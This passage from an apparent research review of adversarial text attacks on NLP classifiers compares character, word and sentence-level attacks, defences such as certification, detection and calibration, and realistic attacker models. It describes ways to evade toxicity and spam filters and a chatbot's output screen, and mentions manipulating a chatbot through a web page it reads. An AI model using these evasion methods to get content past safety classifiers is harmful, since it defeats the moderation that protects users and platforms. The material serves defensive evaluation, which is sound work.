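The three words produce values between 1.3 and 1.8, but the proof has to cover everything between 1.0 and 2.1. The 1.0 comes from a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, a combination that no word on the list has. This extra width never makes a proof wrong, but it can prevent the program from certifying a text whose label no substitution could change.

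Every further layer can widen the ranges. Jia and colleagues make the ranges much tighter by training the network to keep its worst possible loss low, but this may not be enough for deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to use on BERT.

Another approach classifies many random copies of a text and works out a statistical guarantee from the results. Chai and colleagues explain that the program calculates a lower confidence limit for the prediction and certifies it if the limit exceeds a threshold, such as 50% when there are two labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a certified method that works with any model because it doesn't depend on the network's structure.

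These guarantees can reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. In the 2022 tests of *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER, a method that uses copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. For the remaining reviews, there is no proof that an attack using substitutions from the list would fail.

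Even a certified text is safe only from the substitutions on the list used in the proof. If the list omits "superb" as a replacement for "fantastic", the proof doesn't cover that substitution. It also doesn't cover typos, extra sentences or reordered clauses unless the researchers included them.

A bad entry on the list causes the opposite problem. If the list permits TextFooler's change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", a certified classifier must give both reviews the same label, even if readers take the second as praise. A longer list covers more attacks, but it is likely to include more bad entries and it widens the ranges in the proof.

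Defenders can prove robustness to some typos as well as some word substitutions. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied interval bound propagation to both character and synonym substitutions. Their classifiers kept comparable accuracy on ordinary texts. Jones and colleagues' robust encodings also let defenders calculate exact accuracy against a fixed set of typos, but Charmer defeated those encodings with typos outside the set.

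### Detecting the replaced words

An operator can try to detect altered texts instead of making the classifier more robust. *RTD-Guard* does this with ELECTRA, a publicly available language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. Word substitution attacks leave similar traces, so Zhu and colleagues use ELECTRA without further training.

For each incoming text, ELECTRA estimates how likely each token is to be a replacement. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens, submits both the original and the masked text to the classifier, and compares its confidence in the label it first returned:

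score = (confidence before masking − confidence after masking)²

With the default threshold of 0.09, a change in confidence of more than 0.3 triggers an alarm.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed the classifier's label from technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). After masking, the classifier gave technology 96%, leaving at most 4% for world news. The score is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)², or 0.25, well above the threshold.

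Zhu and colleagues look for odd words rather than influential ones because the most influential words in an ordinary review often carry its meaning, and masking them can change the label and cause a false alarm. The oddest words in ordinary text tend to be names and rare terms, which usually matter less to the classification.

The detector caught 97.5% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News and 98.1% of those by PWWS and BAE, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts. It caught every attack by Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler, which makes sense because many of that version's changes are ungrammatical word forms, such as "Recall Voted", that a model trained to find misplaced words should detect easily. Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for classification alone.

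A false-alarm rate of 10% would still overwhelm most moderators. If 100 of every 100,000 posts were attacks, the detector would catch about 98 of them and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be a real attack. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The test texts all came from word-level attacks on an undefended BERT classifier. An attacker who suspected that the operator used ELECTRA could download it and discard any substitutes that it marked as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. An attacker could also submit harmless texts written to look altered, setting off false alarms until the operator no longer trusted the detector.

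### Does protection carry over between levels?

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tests whether training a classifier against word substitutions also protects it from typos, which would make the choice of attack to study matter less. The researchers used BERT on SST film reviews. They trained some classifiers on Charmer's attacks, limited to one character edit, and others on TextGrad, which uses gradients to choose word changes. They trained each kind five times from different starting points. The table gives the average success rates of Charmer, again limited to one edit, and TextFooler.

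| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Charmer, one edit | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Neither kind of training helped against the other kind of attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that training against TextGrad even makes classifiers more vulnerable to typos. But the increase was only 3.3 points, and the rate varied by nearly five points between training runs, so there may have been no real change.

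At first sight, these results suggest that word substitutions are harder to defend against than typos. Training against typos cut Charmer's successes by about two thirds and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by five points. Training against word substitutions cut TextFooler's successes by only a quarter and lowered accuracy by more than eleven points.

However, the comparison favours the defence against typos. That defence was trained and tested on the same one-edit attack, whereas the defence against word substitutions was trained on TextGrad and tested on TextFooler, which could change many words. TextFooler's successes also include many substitutions that human raters rejected. To resist them all, a classifier would sometimes have to keep its original label after the text's meaning had changed.

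Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found slightly more carry-over from typo training to word substitution in a different setting. They added DeepWordBug's typos to the training data of DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, and tested it on short film reviews. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler and from 20.4% to 26.1% under PWWS, which both substitute words.

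### Classifiers that only appear robust

The same study found that a defence can score well without making a classifier harder to fool. Most attacks need to measure how each edit changes the classifier's confidence. If the classifier reports nearly 100% confidence for every text, the attack has little to guide it and may fail even though a successful edit exists.

A single number, the temperature T, controls this confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities with

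P(label) = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all labels

Suppose "positive" has a raw score of 3 and "negative" has 1, and an edit cuts the gap from 2 points to 1. At a temperature of T = 1, the confidence in "positive" falls from 88% to 73%, so the attacker can tell that the edit helped. At T = 0.1, it stays above 99.99%. Changing the temperature never changes the label, because "positive" still has the higher score.

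Raina and colleagues tested this by artificially raising the confidence of an ordinary classifier. They also examined DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that produces overconfident classifiers as a side effect. An attacker can undo the overconfidence by choosing a temperature that makes the classifier's confidence match its accuracy ("calibration"). The attacker then uses the calibrated scores to search for damaging edits and submits the edited texts to the unmodified classifier.

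| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler, calibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | – | 20.11% | – |
| Confidence raised | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |

These are accuracies under attack, so higher figures are better for the defender. DDi-AT appeared to triple the classifier's resistance to both word substitutions and typos, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after calibration. An attacker can calibrate the scores with ordinary labelled texts, which would arouse less suspicion than thousands of near-identical queries. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend including calibration in every robustness test.

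They also found a real but smaller benefit from training at a high temperature, which pushes the classifier to separate its raw scores more widely. After calibration, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler's attack and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug's. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one percentage point. Because this method doesn't train on any particular attack, it can improve resistance to both typos and word substitutions.

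### Thirteen defences on one dataset

In December 2025, Chai and colleagues published the closest thing to a direct comparison of defences at different levels. They trained BERT to recognise rumours in PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events that journalists had labelled. The attacks were DeepWordBug for typos, Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler for words, and TREPAT, which uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the details of the detector. These are the average attack success rates over 20 runs for some of the defences:

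| Defence | Typos | Word substitution | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.86% | 58.28% | 43.60% |
| Adversarial training | 50.64% | 48.70% | 39.67% |
| Random synonym copies (SAFER) | 47.32% | 47.20% | 45.43% |
| Detection and restoration | 31.79% | 30.24% | 33.54% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19.42% | 20.98% | 19.80% |
| Averaging over rewrites, BERT | 16.02% | 16.36% | 23.34% |
| Averaging over rewrites, five models | 12.08% | 15.22% | 14.95% |

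The last two rows show results for Chai and colleagues' own method. Ten of the 13 existing defences they tested protected BERT alone, and the other three combined it with four related models. Against 11 of the 13, typos and word substitutions had success rates within three percentage points of each other. Against the other two, word substitutions had success rates 7 and 11 points higher, so these results show at most a small advantage for word-level attacks.

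Like SAFER, Hauser and colleagues' defence classifies several copies of a text with randomly substituted words. SAFER reduced the success of word substitution by only 11 points, which is a reason to doubt that Hauser and colleagues' 3.93% would hold against an informed attacker. This result doesn't show that their defence would fail, because the data, the lists of substitutes and the training all differed.

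The strict version of TextFooler succeeded far more often here than on the other tasks Morris and colleagues tested, where its success rate was 5% to 15%. Deciding whether a tweet is a rumour may depend more on small details of wording than recognising a positive review does. DeepWordBug is a much weaker attack than Charmer, so the typo figures probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

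Chai and colleagues' method asks a language model to rewrite the incoming text several times while keeping its meaning. The detector scores the original and all the rewrites, and the program averages the scores. The rewriting can remove a typo, an odd synonym or an awkward phrase without first identifying which kind of attack produced it. The researchers derive a lower limit on the chance of a correct result with N rewrites:

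P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² ÷ ((N + 1) × δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the decision threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.3, four rewrites guarantee at least 80% and nine guarantee at least 90%.

This limit assumes that the original and the rewrites are independent, typical examples of texts with the same meaning. But an attacker deliberately chooses an atypical one, and a rewrite may keep some of the words that fooled the detector. The language model could also soften a threat or change a claim when rewriting, as in the paraphrase attacks. The formula doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who searches for texts whose rewrites also fool the detector.

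## Which attacks would a real adversary use?

In most of these experiments, a researcher first decided what the attacker may change. A real attacker has no such rules and will use whatever gets the message through with the least effort. For abusive comments, the evidence suggests that attackers would use misspellings and added words. Spam and disinformation have to convince their readers, so a newly written message is a more plausible attack there. Attackers have little reason to search for synonyms in either case.

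### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. A subtle change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily and may get to use it for longer. But an attacker who can't find one can make an obvious change instead. For example, a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over or put a bag over it, rather than make the tiny changes to the sign that research papers often imagine.

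The paper's five classes of attacker apply to text as follows, with invented examples.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given text with undetectable changes | A comment with one invisible character |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given text with any changes that keep its content | A leaked memo, reposted with odd spellings |
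| Non-suspicious input | Any text that looks genuine | A fake hotel review |
| Content-constrained input | Any text that carries the required content | An advertisement for a particular pill |
| Unconstrained input | Any text | Nonsense that sets off false alarms |

Gilmer and colleagues classify email spam as content-constrained, because a spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can word it in any way. Some spammers put the words in an image designed from scratch to get past the filter. That attack has no original text to alter, so it isn't a character, word or sentence attack.

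In the paper's simplest attack, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered examples and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. If a spam filter is 99.3% accurate and misses spam at its overall error rate, 7 in every 1,000 spam messages get through, so a spammer who sends a million reaches 7,000 inboxes.

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary texts makes this attack easier. Robust encodings, for example, cost BERT 8.5 points of accuracy on unaltered film reviews, which more than doubled its error rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the other attacks are. Against Charmer, when it kept to the five limits on typos, the encodings raised accuracy by about 80 points. If a share p of all texts comes from such attackers, the defence breaks even when

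8.5 × (1 − p) = 80 × p

which gives p ≈ 9.6%. An operator who expects fewer than about one attacked text in ten would make fewer errors without the defence. If the attackers ignore the five limits, the defence never breaks even, because Charmer then succeeds every time.

### What the attacker wants from the message

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that researchers use adversarial text for several purposes, such as finding security flaws, testing classifiers on unusual input and producing extra training data. Small, natural changes make good training data, but an attacker aims only to get past the detector and convey the malicious meaning.

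Chen and colleagues make four complaints about attacks that supposedly reveal security problems. Most need the classifier's scores, though a website shows only whether it accepted the message. Many allow only changes that people won't notice, which serves no purpose if the insult is still clear. Word substitution and paraphrasing can take hundreds of queries. And the attacks rely on language models or synonym databases, though anyone can post abuse without them. Chen and colleagues would judge an attack first by its success rate, whether the malicious meaning survives and how many queries it takes, and then by the size of the change and the quality of the writing.

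An obscene joke about a toaster illustrates the difference between PWWS, a synonym attack, and a realistic attack. PWWS changes "toaster" to "wassailer", which ruins the joke. The joke still works when a realistic attacker puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end.

### Security datasets and a simple attack

Classifying film reviews and news topics has little to do with security, so Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering five tasks: detecting untrustworthy news, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive company information. Na and colleagues later used Advbench to test Q-FAKER. Some of the labels are rough proxies for harm. In one "disinformation" dataset, for example, the classifier must distinguish verified Amazon reviews of beauty products from unverified ones, although an unverified review may be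 honest.

Their attack, ROCKET, uses only the labels the classifier outputs. It first adds a few distracting words to the beginning or end of the text, drawn from words common in texts with the label the attacker wants. It then picks words at random and makes random character edits, such as inserting a space or swapping two letters, until the label changes or it reaches its query limit. The researchers based the rules for these changes on real users' messages, practitioners' experience, research papers, reports on competitions and their own intuition, so ROCKET only partly reflects observed attacker behavior.

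The table gives the success rates of three attacks against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. DeepWordBug ran in the stronger of its two settings.

| Dataset | BERT-Attack (word) | DeepWordBug (character) | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news (LUN) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.2% (287) | 7.2% (300) |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 43.0% (1,625) | 12.4% (162) | 38.7% (219) |
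| Computer-written reviews (CGFake) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Hateful tweets (HSOL) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.0% (264) | 1.1% (60) |
| Spam (Enron) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |
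| Sensitive information (FAS) | 92.4% (306) | 77.6% (40) | 82.0% (53) |

By success rate alone, ROCKET is not clearly better. BERT-Attack had the highest rate on five datasets and ROCKET on four. But BERT-Attack needed between 6 and 72 times as many queries as ROCKET, and its texts often lost the malicious meaning. Human annotators scored how well the meaning survived, where 2 means that it survived in every text they judged:

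| Attack | Toxic comments | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If half of each annotator score fairly estimates the share of valid texts, BERT-Attack's 56.8% on hateful tweets falls to about 10%, while ROCKET's 72.4% barely changes. On Amazon reviews, the estimates are about 10% for BERT-Attack and 34% for ROCKET. The annotators didn't score the sensitive-information texts, so BERT-Attack's lead there may or may not be real.

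The comparison has two other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues gave the older attacks only labels, although most were designed to use scores. They also tested only one classifier, BERT. Still, most websites face attackers who see only labels, and the results suggest that a crude attack works at least as well for them as a sophisticated one.

### Are synonyms and paraphrases implausible?

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) call synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spam and social media. They argue that a user would need to know the model's training data or internals, or have unlimited access to its predictions, to find a substitute that fools it. Ordinary users are more likely to insert symbols, mistype a name or spell a word as it sounds.

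Eger and Benz's benchmark, Zéroe, contains ten kinds of character change that need no search. For the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless", removing the vowels gives "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss", and cutting off final letters gives "Adversaria attack are harmles". Other changes insert symbols between letters, join words together or replace letters with similar-looking ones. Eger and Benz chose changes that leave the text readable to people, except for one that shuffles all the letters of a word, which they included for completeness. A program applies each change at random to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words.

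They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, on three tasks. One was labelling toxic comments, which they measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing. RoBERTa's AUC on unaltered comments was 0.93. Inserting symbols at the highest level cut it by about 30%, to roughly 0.65. Phonetic spellings cut it by at most 10%.

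Look-alike letters and inserted symbols did the most damage on all three tasks. Joined words and ordinary typos harmed the toxicity classifier less than the other two, perhaps because its training comments already contained many of them. On toxic comments, training on the kind of change the attacker later used recovered an average of 12 points. Training on all the other kinds recovered 9, which is the more realistic figure because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

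Zéroe includes no synonyms or paraphrases, so it can't show that they are weaker. Eger and Benz concede that a correction step in front of the model could probably fix many of the errors. Their argument about access still applies to synonym attacks that make hundreds of queries, but less to paraphrases, which anyone can now get from a language model. In the fact-checking experiment by Bethany and colleagues, ten true-or-false answers per claim were enough for many attacks to succeed.

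### When clumsy text costs the attacker

Other researchers doubt that obvious changes are a realistic threat. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that invalid words can hardly threaten a real system, because people easily spot them and grammar software detects them. It concludes that practical attacks must go unnoticed and keep the grammar and meaning intact. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* also treats imperceptibility as necessary.

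Attackers don't always need fluent text, because a person who notices a misspelled insult has still read the insult. Fluency matters more when the attacker needs the reader's trust. A customer who receives a badly spelled message from "your bank" may delete it. Chen and colleagues accept this point, and write that spam and fake news work better for the attacker when they are fluent.

Obvious changes also make bulk messages easier to filter. If every message contains "v!agra", the operator can add that spelling to a blocklist. Gilmer and colleagues note that the order of moves matters. A defender who has seen the attacker's texts can train on them, so a fixed trick becomes less effective once it is common.

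These are good reasons to write fluently, but they don't favour word substitution. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected computer alteration in 60% of the reviews that had substituted words. An attacker who needs fluent text would do better to rewrite the message or write a new one.

### Spellings that people already use

*Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le, Lee and colleagues, uses more than 18 million texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and news comments to find out which changes people really make. It extracts over 600,000 variant spellings from these texts, including "republikan", "dirrrty", "de-pres-sion" and "democRATs". Its attack, ANTHRO, uses these spellings instead of inventing its own.

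The extraction relies on sound. Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues extended it to treat "1" as "l" and "@" as "a", and optionally to keep more of the opening letters. ANTHRO accepts a spelling as a variant of a word if the two have the same sound code and a small edit distance. In the attacks, a word and its variant had to share their first two letters and differ by at most one edit.

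Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the misspellings that other attacks produce. They generated variants of offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments and on Reddit, where they counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
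| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

VIPER adds accents to letters, and the version of DeepWordBug in this test replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. ANTHRO should score highest because it takes its spellings from human writing, so the low figures for the other attacks are more informative. Even character-level attacks can be unrealistic, and commenters seem to prefer changes they can type on an ordinary keyboard.

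The next table shows how often each of four attacks made a classifier label an abusive text as harmless. The figures are averages over three datasets, calculated from the published results. "Cleaned" means that software first removed accents, replaced look-alike letters and corrected the spelling.

| Attack | BERT | BERT, cleaned | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
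| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |

The paper's headline figures, about 83% and 91%, are for the combined attack, which includes machine-made typos. Human spellings alone succeeded 63% and 84% of the time after cleaning. The corrector often failed to fix them, partly because it is designed for common mistakes close to the original word, and a writer can keep repeating a letter to move further from that word. RoBERTa also distinguishes capitals from small letters, so "democRATs" can mislead it, but this version of BERT ignores capitalization.

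Readers also preferred the human spellings. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favor ANTHRO over TextBugger, crowd workers gave ANTHRO 0.82 for keeping the meaning and 0.71 for looking like human writing. Professional annotators gave it 0.75 and 0.70.

But ANTHRO's success rates don't measure how often real commenters get past a filter, because a program used the classifier's scores to decide which words to change and which human-written spellings to use. On 200 toxic texts, the precision of Google's Perspective toxicity service (presumably the share it still flagged) fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when a program put human spellings in half of each text at random, and to 0.12 when the changes came from the combined attack. A typical commenter's changes are closer to the random ones.

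Spam provides older evidence of the same kind. Gilmer and colleagues praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who found that spammers deliberately misspelled words associated with spam, and who designed a filter to withstand this. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people who promoted illicit goods online used only simple tricks.

All of these observations predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They show that people misspelled words to get past filters when fluent rewriting took skill or time, but not how many attackers have since changed methods.

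### A spam filter

A spammer needs strangers to trust a message enough to click a link or send money. Clumsy text undermines that trust, especially in a message that imitates a bank or an employer. It matters less in a crude advertisement, whose sender can accept a tiny response rate.

The spammer can open an account with the same email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones land in the junk folder. These tests reveal the filter's labels but not its scores. A few dozen tests per campaign seem feasible, but thousands of near-identical messages would give the operator examples to train on. One round of testing can serve a whole campaign, because the spammer can send a wording that passes to many recipients before the filter adapts.

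Small edits work poorly against spam classifiers. In Advbench, no attack fooled BERT on more than 6.5% of spam, and ROCKET used nearly 60 queries per message. A 300-word email contains so much evidence that a few misspellings rarely change the result. The Enron dataset may exaggerate this robustness, since its legitimate messages come from employees of one company and its spam comes from elsewhere, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the company's business. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues removed the subject lines and addresses, which a deployed filter could also use to detect spam.

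The most plausible attack is at the sentence level: the spammer writes a new message around the link or offer they need to deliver. They aren't tied to an original text, so they gain nothing by preserving its wording. They can also misspell a few suspicious words and add some innocent text with little extra effort. Q-FAKER's success rate on spam was at most 5.1%, but this is weak evidence against this conclusion because Q-FAKER kept the first half of each original message.

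### Comment moderation

Someone who posts abuse needs the target and other readers to understand it, but doesn't need their trust. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) accordingly requires the altered text to contain the same abusive language as the original and still get a much lower toxicity score. Odd spelling does the poster little harm and can even add to the insult, as "democRATs" does. The main risk is that readers can report the comment to a human moderator, who will have no trouble reading it.

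A commenter can see whether a comment appears, but platforms can suspend people who keep trying, so a handful of attempts is more realistic than hundreds. Commenters can still copy spellings that worked for others, which spreads the search over many people. Some may also have had access to the classifier's scores. Perspective was open to the public when Le and colleagues tested it in 2022, and they listed Reddit, Disqus and the *New York Times* among its users. An attacker could therefore have tested a comment on Perspective and posted only the final version.

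All this favours character-level changes, perhaps with a few harmless words added, as when Gröndahl and colleagues added "love". The comments are short, so disguising one insult can remove most of the evidence a classifier uses. On hateful tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time and DeepWordBug 85.4%, each with about 20 queries, though DeepWordBug's texts more often lost their meaning. Both would succeed less often within three or four attempts.

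Disinformation on the same platform is different because a false report about a power plant has to look credible, and its author has time to rewrite it. The most plausible attack is therefore a fluent rewrite, as for spam, even if the same classifier screens both kinds of post.

### A screen on a chatbot's output

Some chatbots pass each reply through a classifier before the user sees it. A user trying to obtain forbidden content wants the reply to get past the classifier and will put up with awkward wording. But the content has to stay accurate as well as recognisable, because a few wrong words may make a set of instructions useless, even if they would leave an insult understandable.

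The attacker also has only indirect control over the text that the classifier screens, because the chatbot writes it in response to the attacker's requests. The usual experiment, in which a program tries one edit after another on a fixed text, is therefore a poor model of the threat. Each attempt produces a new reply, so the attacker can't easily tell which of the changed words altered the classifier's decision.

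Every request is in effect a query, and the user sees whether a reply arrives. An operator can link the requests to an account, limit their number and act on repeated refusals. The number of attempts a user can make depends largely on how closely the operator watches and how easily a banned user can open another account.

Changing the form of the whole reply is the most plausible threat, because a chatbot can reword a long text without extra work from the user. This is an attack at the sentence level or above. A test should therefore measure whether the output screen recognises forbidden content in many different wordings, and whether the content that gets through is still usable. Chen, Eger, Le and their colleagues didn't test output screens, so this conclusion is based on the structure of the problem rather than on their results.

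A third party may instead manipulate the chatbot to mislead its user, for example through a web page that the chatbot reads. The reply then has to be fluent, like a scam email, because the user may otherwise become suspicious.

### One test for all three levels

An operator who runs only TextFooler or only DeepWordBug learns about one kind of attacker. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader test with a program called RobTest, which covers eight kinds of change to the text and marks each as typical of ordinary users, malicious users or both.

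| Level | Kind of change | Ordinary users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typos | yes | yes |
| Character | Look-alike letters | yes | yes |
| Character | Phonetic spellings | yes | yes |
| Word | Synonyms | yes | no |
| Word | Other words that fit the context | yes | no |
| Word | Different word forms | yes | no |
| Sentence | Different sentence structure | yes | no |
| Sentence | Irrelevant added text | no | yes |

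The marks are the researchers' judgements, not counts of what users do. The researchers treat synonyms as natural variety that a good classifier should handle, which is a sound reason to test them even if no attacker uses them. The mark for sentence structure looks out of date because spammers can now have a language model rewrite their messages.

RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of change and reports two figures. The average score is the share of altered versions that the classifier labels correctly. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly. These are the results for typos on film reviews, with a version of RoBERTa that was 95.3% accurate on unaltered ones:

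| Degree of change | Random typos, average | Random typos, worst case | Typos guided by scores, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% | 29.7% |
| 0.4 | 60.6% | 0.2% | 11.8% |

The average applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the worst case to one who gets at least 100. A commenter with five attempts falls somewhere in between. At the lowest degree of change, an attacker with one attempt fails about nine times in ten, while one with at least 100 defeats the classifier on nearly two thirds of the reviews. The number of queries a platform allows can therefore matter more than the type of typo.

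In the last column, the classifier appears to resist a better-informed attacker more successfully. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test, since an attacker can always ignore extra information. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guided attack did worse because it changed only the most influential words, which left it fewer options. The operator should rely on the lower figure.

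To summarise each kind of change in one number, RobTest starts with the score θ₁ at the highest degree of change and works down to the lowest:

V₁ = θ₁, then Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

With β = 0.5, the score at the lowest degree counts for half of the result, the next for a quarter, and so on. For random typos in the worst case, this gives 21.4%. Lightly altered texts get the most weight because they are more likely to be valid. When people checked texts from three attacks, they judged only 31.5% of those with typos valid, 25.5% of those with words chosen from context, and 20.0% of those with synonyms. The degree of change predicted validity better than grammar, fluency or sentence similarity did. An operator who wants to give heavily altered texts more weight should raise β. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β does this, but in their formula it has the opposite effect.

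One overall score would hide the differences between the three cases. A comment platform should look mainly at the worst-case results for character changes and added text, and limit the number of versions tried to what a user could plausibly submit. Rewritten sentences matter more for a spam filter, and a fairer test would replace RobTest's changes in sentence structure with complete new messages. A chatbot screen should be tested on replies that a chatbot has produced, because altered film reviews are weak evidence of how it would handle them.
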